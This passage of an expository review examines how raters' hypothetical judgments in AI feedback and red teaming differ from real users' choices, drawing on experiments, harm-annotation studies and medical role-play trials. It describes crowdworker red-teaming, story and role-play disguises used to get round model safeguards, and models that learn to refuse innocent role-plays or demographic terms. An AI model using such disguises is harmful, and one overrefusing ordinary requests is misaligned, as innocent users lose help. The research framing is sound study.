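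Participants' reasons were more varied than the usual labels suggest. Some thought that two people in pain could at least comfort each other. Others said that fate had decided who sat where and they did not want to be responsible. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the leading theory of moral judgment, objects to calling every decision to act utilitarian and every decision not to act deontological. By that rule, a person who leaves the shock with the pair because they can comfort each other would count as a deontologist, even though that reason is about consequences. A reward model trained only on which option raters picked can likewise attribute the choice to the wrong feature.

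Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested ranking over a much longer period. He gave 15 new trolley problems to 301 people who had answered six hypothetical ones four to five years before. In the new problems, the trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses instead of killing people. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss of life were more likely to choose the smaller loss of money whenever the two tracks differed (one-tailed p = 0.003). Those who had not diverted the trolley when this would have reduced the deaths were also more likely to make the same choice with bonuses (p = 0.035). Evidence of a link was weaker for people who had diverted it without reducing the deaths.

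As with the mice, some personal characteristics related differently to hypothetical and real choices. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the tendency to check an intuitive answer, were less likely to be consistent utilitarians in the hypothetical problems but more likely when bonuses were at stake. A developer who chose raters with high scores on such a test could therefore make hypothetical judgments less utilitarian while believing they had made real choices more utilitarian.

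Each choice had only a small chance of taking effect. For each group, a computer randomly picked one of 15 scenarios and one member to decide. In a scenario with five bonuses on one track and one on the other, the group had seven members, so each person's decision had about a 1% chance of taking effect (1/15 × 1/7). Similarly, one rater's label among thousands will rarely change how a model behaves. But Dickinson's participants knew exactly how many people would lose a bonus if their choice counted.

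### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied the same problem with prices. Hypothetical bias in willingness to pay is how much more people say they would pay than they actually pay when the purchase is real. If someone says she would give $27 for a lamp and then gives only $20, the ratio of stated to actual price is 1.35. Averages of this bias measure how much people overstate, not whether the people who name the highest prices also pay the most.

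Estimates of how much people overstate their values when a choice is hypothetical vary widely. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, reviewed 29 experiments and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual values of 1.35 across 28 studies. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average bias of 21% across 77 studies.

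Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between a mean and a median. If nine studies find a ratio of 1.35 and one finds 15, the median is 1.35 and the mean is 2.7. Murphy and colleagues found a similar distribution, with a few very high values. The goods being valued also differ. Shoppers know roughly what a toaster costs, but hardly anyone has bought a cleaner lake, which is the kind of good environmental economists often ask about.

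If people overstate what they would pay for everything by the same factor, their preference between two equally priced products won't change. But overstating can change their choice when one option costs more and they don't actually have to pay. Suppose a chatbot could tell the user with the locked shed to call a locksmith for $120 or explain a free method that might scratch the door. A rater says she would pay $150 to avoid the scratch, so she prefers the locksmith. If she overstates by 21%, she would really pay about $124 and still prefer the locksmith. If she overstates by 35%, she would really pay only about $111 and choose the free method.

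The same could happen when a reply recommends a lawyer, a specialist or a week's delay, because such advice looks responsible and the rater doesn't have to pay the fee or wait the week. The meta-analyses concern purchases, not ratings of advice, so they give a reason to look for this bias in feedback data but don't show how large it would be.

### Voters and employers

Developers usually care more about which features of a case affect people's choices than about the overall average. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested whether survey experiments match real behaviour in this respect. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Before each vote, voters received an official description of the applicant, with details such as country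 of origin. The results gave the researchers a behavioural benchmark, a record of what people did in a comparable real situation.

The researchers then asked a sample of the same population to judge invented applicants described in similar terms. Some respondents read vignettes, which are short written descriptions, while others saw the details in a table, a format known as a conjoint design. Some judged one applicant at a time and others judged two side by side. The results from tables with two applicants were closest to the real votes. On average, the estimated effect of each detail on support was within 2 percentage points of its effect in those votes.

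The survey respondents and the voters gave similar weight to applicants' characteristics, but this doesn't show that the survey would have predicted how many applicants the voters accepted. If respondents had been 20 percentage points more likely than voters to accept every applicant, the estimated effect of coming from one country rather than another would have been the same.

In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Sociological Science), Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent applications from invented candidates to real employers in Germany and recorded the responses. They also had employers judge candidates in vignettes. The effects of candidates' characteristics in the vignettes did not match those in the field experiment.

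One likely reason for the difference is that the Swiss referendum already resembled a survey. Voters read a short description of a stranger, marked a ballot in private and knew that one vote would rarely decide the outcome. Survey respondents did almost the same thing with an invented stranger. An employer with a vacancy, by contrast, has a stack of applications, little time and the prospect of working with whoever gets the job. The same employer answering a survey may weigh every detail carefully because the researchers included it. Vignettes also leave out reasons for not replying that are unrelated to the candidate, such as having already found someone.

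Some of the mismatch could also come from a difference in overall invitation rates. Suppose good grades add 0.5 to the log-odds of an interview in both settings. An employer who would otherwise invite 50% of candidates will invite 62% of those with good grades, while one who would otherwise invite 10% will invite 15%. The effect is 12 percentage points in the first case and less than 6 in the second, even though grades carry the same weight. Survey answers have no consequences, so respondents may invite more candidates than they would in real hiring, and this can make it look as if they weigh grades differently.

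These explanations rest on a comparison between two studies that also differ in country, period and subject. Still, they suggest that it is more useful to ask how closely a hypothetical task resembles the real one than whether hypothetical judgments are valid in general.

### Verdicts without visible consequences

Raters' work resembles the Swiss survey in that they usually see two options side by side, they judge from text alone, and they have little individual influence. This is a reason for optimism about the weights when a developer wants to know how people would choose between the same two replies on a screen. But if the developer wants to know what a user would do after reading the reply, the raters are closer to the employers, because they don't have to pay the locksmith or explain the scratched door as the user does.

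This difference remains even when the data comes from real users. When Katya, the former journalist, assessed real users' conversations, her judgments were still hypothetical because the users already had their replies. The civil rights attorney who earns $400 an hour has a financial reason to be careful, but the payment makes her answerable to the developer rather than a client.

No fixed correction would make hypothetical judgments match real choices. Subtracting a constant from every preference for inaction might have helped with the mice but would have made the results for the meals worse. Developers can't assume that raters are always too cautious or always too bold in hypothetical cases, because the direction of the error seems to depend on what is at stake and who stands to lose.

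The difference between hypothetical judgments and choices with real consequences is also easy to miss when its direction varies by topic. Suppose hypothetical judgments favour refusals by an extra 10 percentage points in requests about physical danger, and favour explanations by an extra 10 points in requests about money. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both, the overall share of refusals will be correct. A developer who checked only that share would miss that the labels were too strict about physical danger and too lenient about money.

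## What do studies of harm annotation and red teaming show?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the judgment shift in AI feedback, though one would be simple to run. Researchers would take one request and one reply, tell half the raters that a real user is waiting for the answer, show the other half a version that looks staged, and compare the ratings. Existing studies of harm ratings and red teaming are indirect evidence, because they varied something other than how artificial the case seemed, or didn't vary the case at all.

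### Playing a malicious user

The closest experiment, in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), varied the user's motive. In it, 480 people played chatbot users, each asking eight harmless-sounding questions, half with an innocent motive and half with a malicious one. Participants asking for classic jokes, for example, were told either that they were compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book or that they wanted to offend people with the jokes. The chatbot then complied, refused, or did something in between, such as answering in vague generalities. Participants rated each reply on 7-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and ethical appropriateness.

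The kind of reply strongly affected these ratings. The assigned motive had a negligible effect on its own, even on ratings of ethical appropriateness, and people preferred full compliance whichever motive they were assigned.

The malicious and innocent motives were both fictitious, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the chatbot's replies to real requests. Participants may have excused it for helping a malicious user because they knew the user was pretend, but there are other possible explanations. They were rating from the user's side, and a malicious user wants an answer too. The researchers had also screened every reply for harmful content, so there was little to excuse in, for example, a list of classic jokes that would be the same whoever asked for it. Participants didn't ignore the motive altogether, since they reacted worse to a refusal when playing a malicious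 user than when playing an innocent one.

Researchers could also ask raters how realistic each scenario seems and compare the answers with their harm ratings. Raters scored both realism and harm for *ManagerBench* (2025), a set of AI-written scenarios for testing autonomous models. Their harm ratings varied a good deal with the type of harm and the setting, but little with which AI model wrote the scenario. Even a strong correlation between realism and harm ratings would be hard to interpret, however, because the less realistic scenarios might also describe different harms.

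That problem is serious because the type of harm strongly affects ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved a crime or danger to a child, explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' traits explained only 2%. People rated prompts about direct, imminent dangers as more harmful than those about social or institutional harm. Far-fetched cases tend to involve direct, imminent dangers. If researchers compared the story of the bomb and the insult with the request about the shed lock, they would probably find higher harm ratings for the bomb story even if raters didn't care whether either scenario was real.

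### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to check whether people judge the same request the same way twice. Using software, they found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings. One researcher then decided that three pairs made the same request in different words and that the other four differed in a way that should affect the rating.

For the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the comparisons showed one person giving scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in other words. The averages for each pair are more informative than such extreme cases:

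| What both prompts ask about | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

More than a fifth of raters sharply changed their ratings of the app, but the two averages are almost equal because the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would treat the two wordings alike. For the reactor, the changes did not cancel out, and the remaining 15-point gap resembles a judgment shift in a way that the app result does not.

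Even the two reactor prompts may not make the same request. The first asks for steps to override the controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone might picture a saboteur in the first and a reckless engineer in the second, and think the saboteur worse.

Sensitivity to wording is also different from sensitivity to artificiality. An AI model wrote every prompt in the PluriHarms set, nothing real followed from any of the ratings, and neither version of the reactor request looks much like a message from an ordinary user. The two versions were about equally artificial, so the gap between their ratings must have some other cause. To show an effect of artificiality, researchers would have to find that ratings change in a consistent direction as cases look more staged, however they are worded.

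The result complicates such an experiment, though, because rewriting an ordinary message to make it look staged also changes its wording, and for the reactor a change of wording alone moved the average by 15 points. A single pair of prompts couldn't separate the two effects, so the experiment would need many pairs. The accidental effects of wording should then largely cancel out and leave the effect of looking staged.

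One of the four non-equivalent pairs is slightly more relevant here because it varies what the user says about herself. Both prompts ask which common objects people use to injure themselves, and in one the user adds that she wants to avoid the risks. The average harm rating was 63.1 with this explanation and 68.4 without it. But 11% of raters rated the prompt with the explanation more than 15 points higher. They may have taken the explanation for a cover story or been careless, but they weren't asked why.

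People also rate ordinary exchanges inconsistently. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one annotator rated the same exchange 10, then 50, then 100. In it, the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given identical exchanges from the same model scores at least 15 points apart, and 18 of them were greetings, thanks or similar pleasantries. They call most of these ratings non-attitudes, meaning answers given without having an opinion. An unstable rating is therefore not a sign that the rater found a case artificial, since the exchange may have given her nothing to judge.

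### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues went on to compare more and less consistent raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect in the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything she had rated:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random set

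A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much among prompts on one topic, such as privacy, as among prompts on any topic. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other raters did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more lenient.

However, a careful rater can also get a high ratio. Li and colleagues generated prompts at graded levels of harm, from benign to extreme, so two prompts about privacy may deserve very different scores. Suppose one rater gives five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, as intended, for a variance of 800. Another gives them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, for a variance of 10. If random sets of each rater's scores also have a variance of 800, the first rater's ratio is 1 and the second's is about 0.01. By this measure the first rater is no better than random, even though she noticed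 the differences between the prompts. Her average score is also 40 points lower. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore come from people who rate everything on a sensitive theme as very harmful.

The finding that 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped also needs correcting. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and classified each prompt as harmful or not by majority, with 50 as the cutoff. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure apparently comes from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. A developer who removed the inconsistent raters would see only the first 17 changes, about 11% of verdicts.

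That is still a lot for a set of safety labels, but both the 11% and the 13.2 points come from comparing different raters on the same cases.

### Raters who defend the reply they rejected

A rater with no firm opinion should be easier to influence, including by how a case looks. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the kind of preferences that developers collect. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's published feedback data. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply the participant had just rejected, under a heading that called it their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better.

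Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experimenters found it when they swapped photographs of faces that people had chosen between. One of Wu's participants had picked a reply that explained how Lucifer came to share a name with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, for being accurate.

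The explanations suggest that some people remembered what they had chosen. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation drew on the reply that the participant had originally picked, even though it was no longer visible. In 21%, it drew on the reply on the screen, and in another 35.5% it was too vague to match to either. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, as Orne's participants did under the "pact of ignorance". So although people failed to report 91% of the swaps, the share they failed to notice could be lower.

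Wu swapped the replies after people had chosen between them. The experiment makes it plausible that many of these preferences are weak enough for a small cue, such as a hint that a request is a test, to change them. It doesn't prove this, because Wu didn't ask how strongly people preferred each reply or give them any such cue before they chose. The result also doesn't measure the share of labels that are wrong, because nobody swaps the replies in ordinary annotation work.

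The result also matters for anyone who hopes to detect a judgment shift by reading raters' explanations. If people can make a sensible case for a reply they rejected a minute earlier, a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the artificiality of a request had no influence. The television writer who had to justify every grade in writing may well have given the real reasons, but the explanations alone are poor evidence of that.

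Wu then reversed some of the labels in the same data and trained reward models on it. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, but changed which reply it preferred in 11% of them. The effect also depended on which labels were reversed. Reversing 30% at random changed the model's preference in 20% of pairs, while reversing the same number among the pairs that had been closest to call changed it in 40%.

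Raters are probably easiest to influence on those pairs, so a shift in judgment confined to close calls could do more damage than its size suggests. The comparison isn't exact, because Wu reversed every label in the affected group, while a shift would reverse only some of them, mostly in one direction.

### Attacks written for pay

In red teaming, everyone knows that each case is a test. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of how Anthropic collected red-teaming data for its early models. In that study, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to misbehave. They picked the more harmful reply at each turn, and Anthropic let them decide what "harmful" meant. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

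Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every set of five conversations. They had a good reason to work fast, since completing two sets an hour would earn them $15 to $19, and completing four would earn twice that. Some reused a formula, such as asking for an insult that began with a certain letter and was aimed at a certain group, changing only the letter and the group. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks.

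The people who wrote these requests mostly didn't want the answers. Someone paid by the conversation has no use for the advice and will repeat the request with the next letter of the alphabet, whereas someone who wants to hurt another person has a particular victim and purpose and will probably notice if the advice is useless. A developer can still learn from such attacks which insults a model will produce, but they are a poor guide to what malicious users ask for. A rater who reads twenty versions of the same formula will also know she is looking at a test.

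Knowing that a case is a test doesn't make it easy to judge. Three reviewers and one of the researchers rated how successful each attack was in a sample of 1,000. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the researcher's ratings were also left out. The raters could read the whole conversation and knew the attacker's aim, but they still often disagreed about whether the chatbot had said something bad.

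One reason may be that raters lack expertise. Ganguli and colleagues point out that it takes some knowledge of chemistry or weapons to tell whether a dangerous-sounding reply is actually dangerous. A rater without that knowledge may well judge the reply by how alarming the request looks.

For LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, crowdworkers held natural conversations, conversations about sensitive topics and deliberately adversarial ones. A developer can use this split to check whether raters are stricter in the adversarial conversations, but the chatbot will also have said different things in them, so the check doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that a conversation is an attack. STAR, a later method from Google DeepMind, assigns each attacker a specific rule to try to make the model break, so attackers have less room to reuse a favourite formula. It also matches annotators to the social group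 that an attack is about, so that they know more about the harm, but the attacks are still obviously tests.

### Innocent questions among the attacks

Some of the "attacks" that Anthropic collected had no connection to any real harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Anthropic published and which other developers have used to train more than 200 models. The "harmless" part of the dataset comes from red teaming. Alongside requests about violent crime, the auditors found one crowdworker asking whether time only flows forward and another asking what the chatbot would write with alphabet soup. These questions are in the data because the people who typed them were supposed to be attacking the chatbot.

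The auditors then read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the chatbot had declined to engage or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

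A rater who labels one reply less harmful than another may not approve of the reply they chose. A reward model is trained only on the comparison, so if raters keep choosing gibberish over abuse, the model may learn that gibberish is a good answer to a difficult question.

The figure of 43.7% may be too high, however. Chehbouni and colleagues accepted the crowdworkers' view of what counted as an attack, and classed a reply as acceptable only if the chatbot refused to go along with it. Taken literally, that rule would make a harmless answer to the question about time unacceptable, because a crowdworker had labeled the question an attack. The audit does not give the number of such questions, so it's hard to say how much they affect the figure.

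A model can learn the same habit even if nobody misjudges a case. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming part of the dataset than in the helpfulness part. A model trained on both parts will see these words mostly in conversations where someone is trying to provoke it, and may learn to treat the words themselves as a warning. The auditors report that training on the data can make models overcautious, and more so for some demographic groups than for others.

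### Excusing and condemning

A rater who thinks a request is a test can wrongly excuse a harmful reply because no real user asked for it, or wrongly condemn a harmless one because the request looks like an attack.

There is little evidence about excusing, where raters go easier on a reply because they suspect a test. They often have good grounds for suspicion, as the biology transcripts on Anthropic's feedback platforms showed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people playing malicious users liked it when the chatbot complied, which fits the idea of excusing, but the replies they saw contained nothing dangerous.

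Anthropic's red-teaming data can't settle it either, because workers had to pick the more harmful of two replies. If a worker thinks two insults are half as bad as usual because no one will be hurt by them, she still picks the same one as worse. To detect the mistake of excusing harm, a developer would need comparisons in which one reply is both more harmful and more helpful than the other. Suppose a rater thinks that explaining how to open the shed lock is 5 points more helpful than refusing but 8 points more harmful. She prefers the refusal by 3 points. If she halves the harm because she is sure that there is no shed, she prefers the explanation by 1 point.

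There is more evidence for condemning, though it can be interpreted in two ways. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts that automatic classifiers had found hard to classify. About 70% of the prompts were adversarial, meaning the original dataset marked them as attempts to get round a model's safeguards, often by wrapping a request in a story or role-play. The students changed the label from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 7.0% of the others.

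Ferrao and colleagues take this to mean that people see through disguises that fool automatic labelling. But the students would have produced the same numbers if they had treated the disguise itself as proof of bad intent. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the intent behind each prompt, and the only evidence of that intent is the prompt itself.

A few details support the researchers' interpretation. Their guidelines told the students to write down the user's underlying goal and leave out the style of the attack. One prompt describes a legendary sharpshooter in a dystopian future but only asks for tips on aiming in a video game, and the annotator marked it completely safe. A classifier trained on the students' labels also did slightly better on other safety datasets than one trained on the original labels (0.811 against 0.800, where 1 is perfect). But people helped to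 label those datasets too, and they may have shared the students' suspicions. The students also agreed only moderately with one another on what was safe or harmful, with a kappa of 0.55.

Suspicion that suits a batch of red-teaming prompts can also be misplaced when the model serves ordinary users. Suppose that half of all malicious requests use a role-play, but only 5% of innocent ones do. In a red-teaming batch where 70% of requests are malicious, a request with a role-play has a 96% chance of being malicious, so a rater who treats every role-play as malicious will nearly always be right. Among ordinary users, of whom perhaps 1% are malicious, the chance is 9%. If the model learns to refuse every role-play, about ten of every eleven requests it refuses from these users will be innocent.

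## Do people standing in for users judge answers as real users do?

Raters and users can disagree for reasons unrelated to how artificial a case seems. For example, the person who typed a role-play request knows whether it was innocent, but a rater who labels it later has to guess, even if every request in her batch came from a real user.

People judge a chatbot's answers from three positions. A *user* has the problem herself. An *actor* plays someone with a problem that a researcher or developer has assigned. An *outsider* reads a conversation in which she took no part. For the request about opening a shed lock, the positions differ roughly as follows:

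| Position | What they know | What they want | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whose shed it is, what the lock looks like and what they have already tried | To get into the shed | A damaged door or a wasted afternoon |
| Actor | What the brief says | To finish the task and collect the pay | A rejected submission or a lost bonus |
| Outsider | What the transcript contains, plus any expertise of their own | To give a rating that fits the guidelines | A poor accuracy score |

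The crowdworkers who typed requests for Anthropic's early models fell between real users and people standing in for them. They chose what to ask, as users do, but the company paid them to chat.

### Feedback inside real conversations

Users often react to an answer in their next message, for example by asking the chatbot to label an axis it left blank. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such reactions in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS users were using Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models.

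Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. The second user message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations. The LMSYS figure is probably too high for the collection as a whole, because earlier researchers had picked those conversations for containing feedback. Most of the feedback was negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing, and rarely offered praise. Silence is hard to interpret because a satisfied user may just leave.

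Real users write these conversations, but they often make up the problems in them. Liu and colleagues describe LMSYS as a site people use mainly to evaluate models, and its conversations contain more odd cases and poorly defined tasks than WildChat's. Someone who asks a riddle to see which model fails is more like a red teamer than like someone who needs help getting into a locked shed. A developer who collects feedback from a live website will therefore still get many constructed cases.

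Training on the feedback had mixed results. Liu and colleagues first used a method that encourages answers that drew praise and discourages those that drew complaints. Vicuna-7B, a small model, scored about the same as before on a benchmark of short questions. On a benchmark of longer and harder questions, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral-7B, another small model, improved in three of four tests and barely changed in the fourth.

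The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the requests that had drawn complaints, either after seeing the complaint or from scratch. Training on the answers informed by the complaint gave better results on the short questions in three of four comparisons, but worse on the harder questions in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow the stated request less closely.

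None of this shows that users' complaints were wrong. An AI model identified the feedback, and in the hand-labelled conversations it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. GPT-4 then scored the trained models' answers to measure whether learning from users had helped, and the users who had complained never saw those answers.

### What an outsider misses in a real case

Another comparison by Liu and colleagues shows how much an outsider's judgment can depend on context. They had a reward model choose between an answer that a user had complained about and the same chatbot's next attempt. In the LMSYS conversations, the reward model chose the second attempt 58% of the time when it was given both the original request and the complaint, but 25% of the time when it was given only the request. An outsider who read only the request and judged as the reward model did would therefore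 choose the answer the user had complained about three times out of four.

Both versions of the comparison used the same conversations, so the 33-point difference can't be due to one set of cases seeming more artificial. Part of the difference may come from users changing their minds rather than explaining what they originally meant. Second attempts may contain apologies or references to the complaint, which look strange to someone who hasn't read it. A reward model may also handle missing context worse than a person would.

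The shed request shows how to separate missing knowledge from a judgment shift. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred the refusal when the request seemed ordinary and 75% when it seemed like a test. If only 10% of people who are really locked out of their own sheds would prefer the refusal, then users and the raters who suspect a test are 65 percentage points apart. The judgment shift accounts for only 15 of those points. The other 50 would remain even if every rater believed the request was real.

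Suppose the developer tells the raters who see the ordinary message that the man owns the shed, and their preference for refusing drops from 60% to 20%. Missing knowledge then accounts for 40 points of the 50-point gap. The other 10 must have another cause, such as the raters not needing anything from the shed. This split is approximate because raters may not believe what the owner knows firsthand and they have only read. People don't fully accept such stipulations even when a researcher vouches for them.

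Ordinary agreement figures can't show how much raters' judgments differ from users' because the raters didn't write the requests. OpenAI's contractors, none of whom had written the requests they judged, agreed with one another more often than Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who had written theirs. But the two companies also used different requests, models and instructions, which could have contributed to the gap.

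### Knowing the situation and knowing the subject

Users usually know more about their own situation than an outsider does, but an outsider may know more about the subject. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied outsiders' knowledge of the subject in *What Users Cannot See*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It replied to each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

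The researchers looked for three behaviours in the replies. Suppose a woman writes that her sister skipped her birthday party out of selfishness. A reply can soothe her by saying that it hurts to be left out, reframe the event by suggesting that her sister had another reason, or endorse her view by agreeing that her sister is selfish. Compared with the ordinary replies, both the friend and the therapist soothed more. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more.

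Two people from a professional counselling programme coded 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults recruited online rated 90 replies, including those 60. The table shows their agreement, as a weighted kappa in the first two rows and a similar statistic in the last.

| Who is compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Average lay rating with average expert rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
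| One lay rater with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Lay raters had the most trouble noticing endorsement. Of the 30 instances both experts identified, a majority of lay raters noticed 18 (60%, confidence interval 42% to 75%). Lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful, with scores averaging between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4. Training on those scores would give a reward model almost no basis for scoring the therapist's reply above the friend's.

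Chi and colleagues present this as a weakness of evaluation based on users' preferences. But their lay raters were judging replies to strangers' posts, and the people who wrote the posts didn't rate anything. The study therefore compares trained outsiders with untrained ones. That makes it less informative about users but more informative about AI feedback, since many people who rate chatbots for a living are also untrained outsiders. Real people wrote the posts for their own reasons, so a lack of training explains the missed endorsements better than artificiality does.

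The experts' judgments also had limits. The experts agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement, and the coding recorded whether a reply agreed with the writer, not whether it should have. Chi and colleagues point out that agreement can be right when someone has been treated unfairly. An expert can see that a reply calls the sister selfish, but may not be able to tell from one post whether she is selfish.

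### Acting out symptoms

Researchers studying how people use a chatbot often assign the problem so that they know the right answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with 1,298 British adults and ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

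Each participant read a brief and played the patient. One brief described a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Both groups then chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had an AI model play the patient.

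| Who consulted the models | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the models received the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| An AI model playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A person playing the patient | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message left out important information. One participant with gallstone symptoms mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

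The chatbots often gave useful information. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. So in at least 31% of the conversations, the participant was shown a relevant condition but didn't include one in their final answer. Someone who rated only the transcript might credit the chatbot for advice that hadn't helped the participant.

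None of the participants had the symptoms they described, though the University of Oxford (2026) announced the results as evidence of risks to "real users seeking help with their own medical symptoms". Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, objected in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Bean and colleagues say they used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that this left out the urgency and stress of a life-threatening illness.

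It isn't obvious whether acting as a patient makes people better or worse at consulting a chatbot. A real patient can press on her stomach to find out where it hurts, and has a much stronger reason to get the answer right than a participant earning £2.25. But an actor isn't in pain and has a brief that lists the relevant details in clear prose. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist quoted in VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, says that someone in blinding pain wouldn't write very good prompts. She adds that patients leave things out because they don't know what matters, and sometimes lie because they are embarrassed, which an actor with assigned symptoms has little reason to be.

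One participant apparently treated the exercise as a test of the chatbot, holding back information and later using it to check the suggested conditions. A worried patient might do that too, but someone who isn't ill is probably more tempted to.

Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. They may have worried less about an invented headache than they would about a real one, but people with real headaches also put off seeing a doctor. Only a comparison with real patients could show whether acting caused the underestimates. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because the control participants were acting too. If acting made everyone equally careless, it wouldn't explain why those with a chatbot named fewer relevant conditions.

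The AI patients did much better than the human actors, and the scenarios in which they most often named a relevant condition were different from those in which the human actors did. This shows that AI actors are a poor replacement for human actors, but it leaves open whether human actors are a good replacement for patients.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and the models they tested are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that newer ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions should help real patients, who may not know which symptoms matter until someone asks. But they make it harder for a participant to play a patient, because the brief may not contain the answers. If the chatbot asks the engineering student whether he has recently hit his head and the brief doesn't mention it, the participant has to invent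 an answer or say "I don't know".

### Ten cents for a right answer

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) assigned people multiple-choice questions to answer with the help of GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a standard test for AI models. The main study had 650 participants. The researchers blocked copying and pasting because people with questions of their own have to put them into words.

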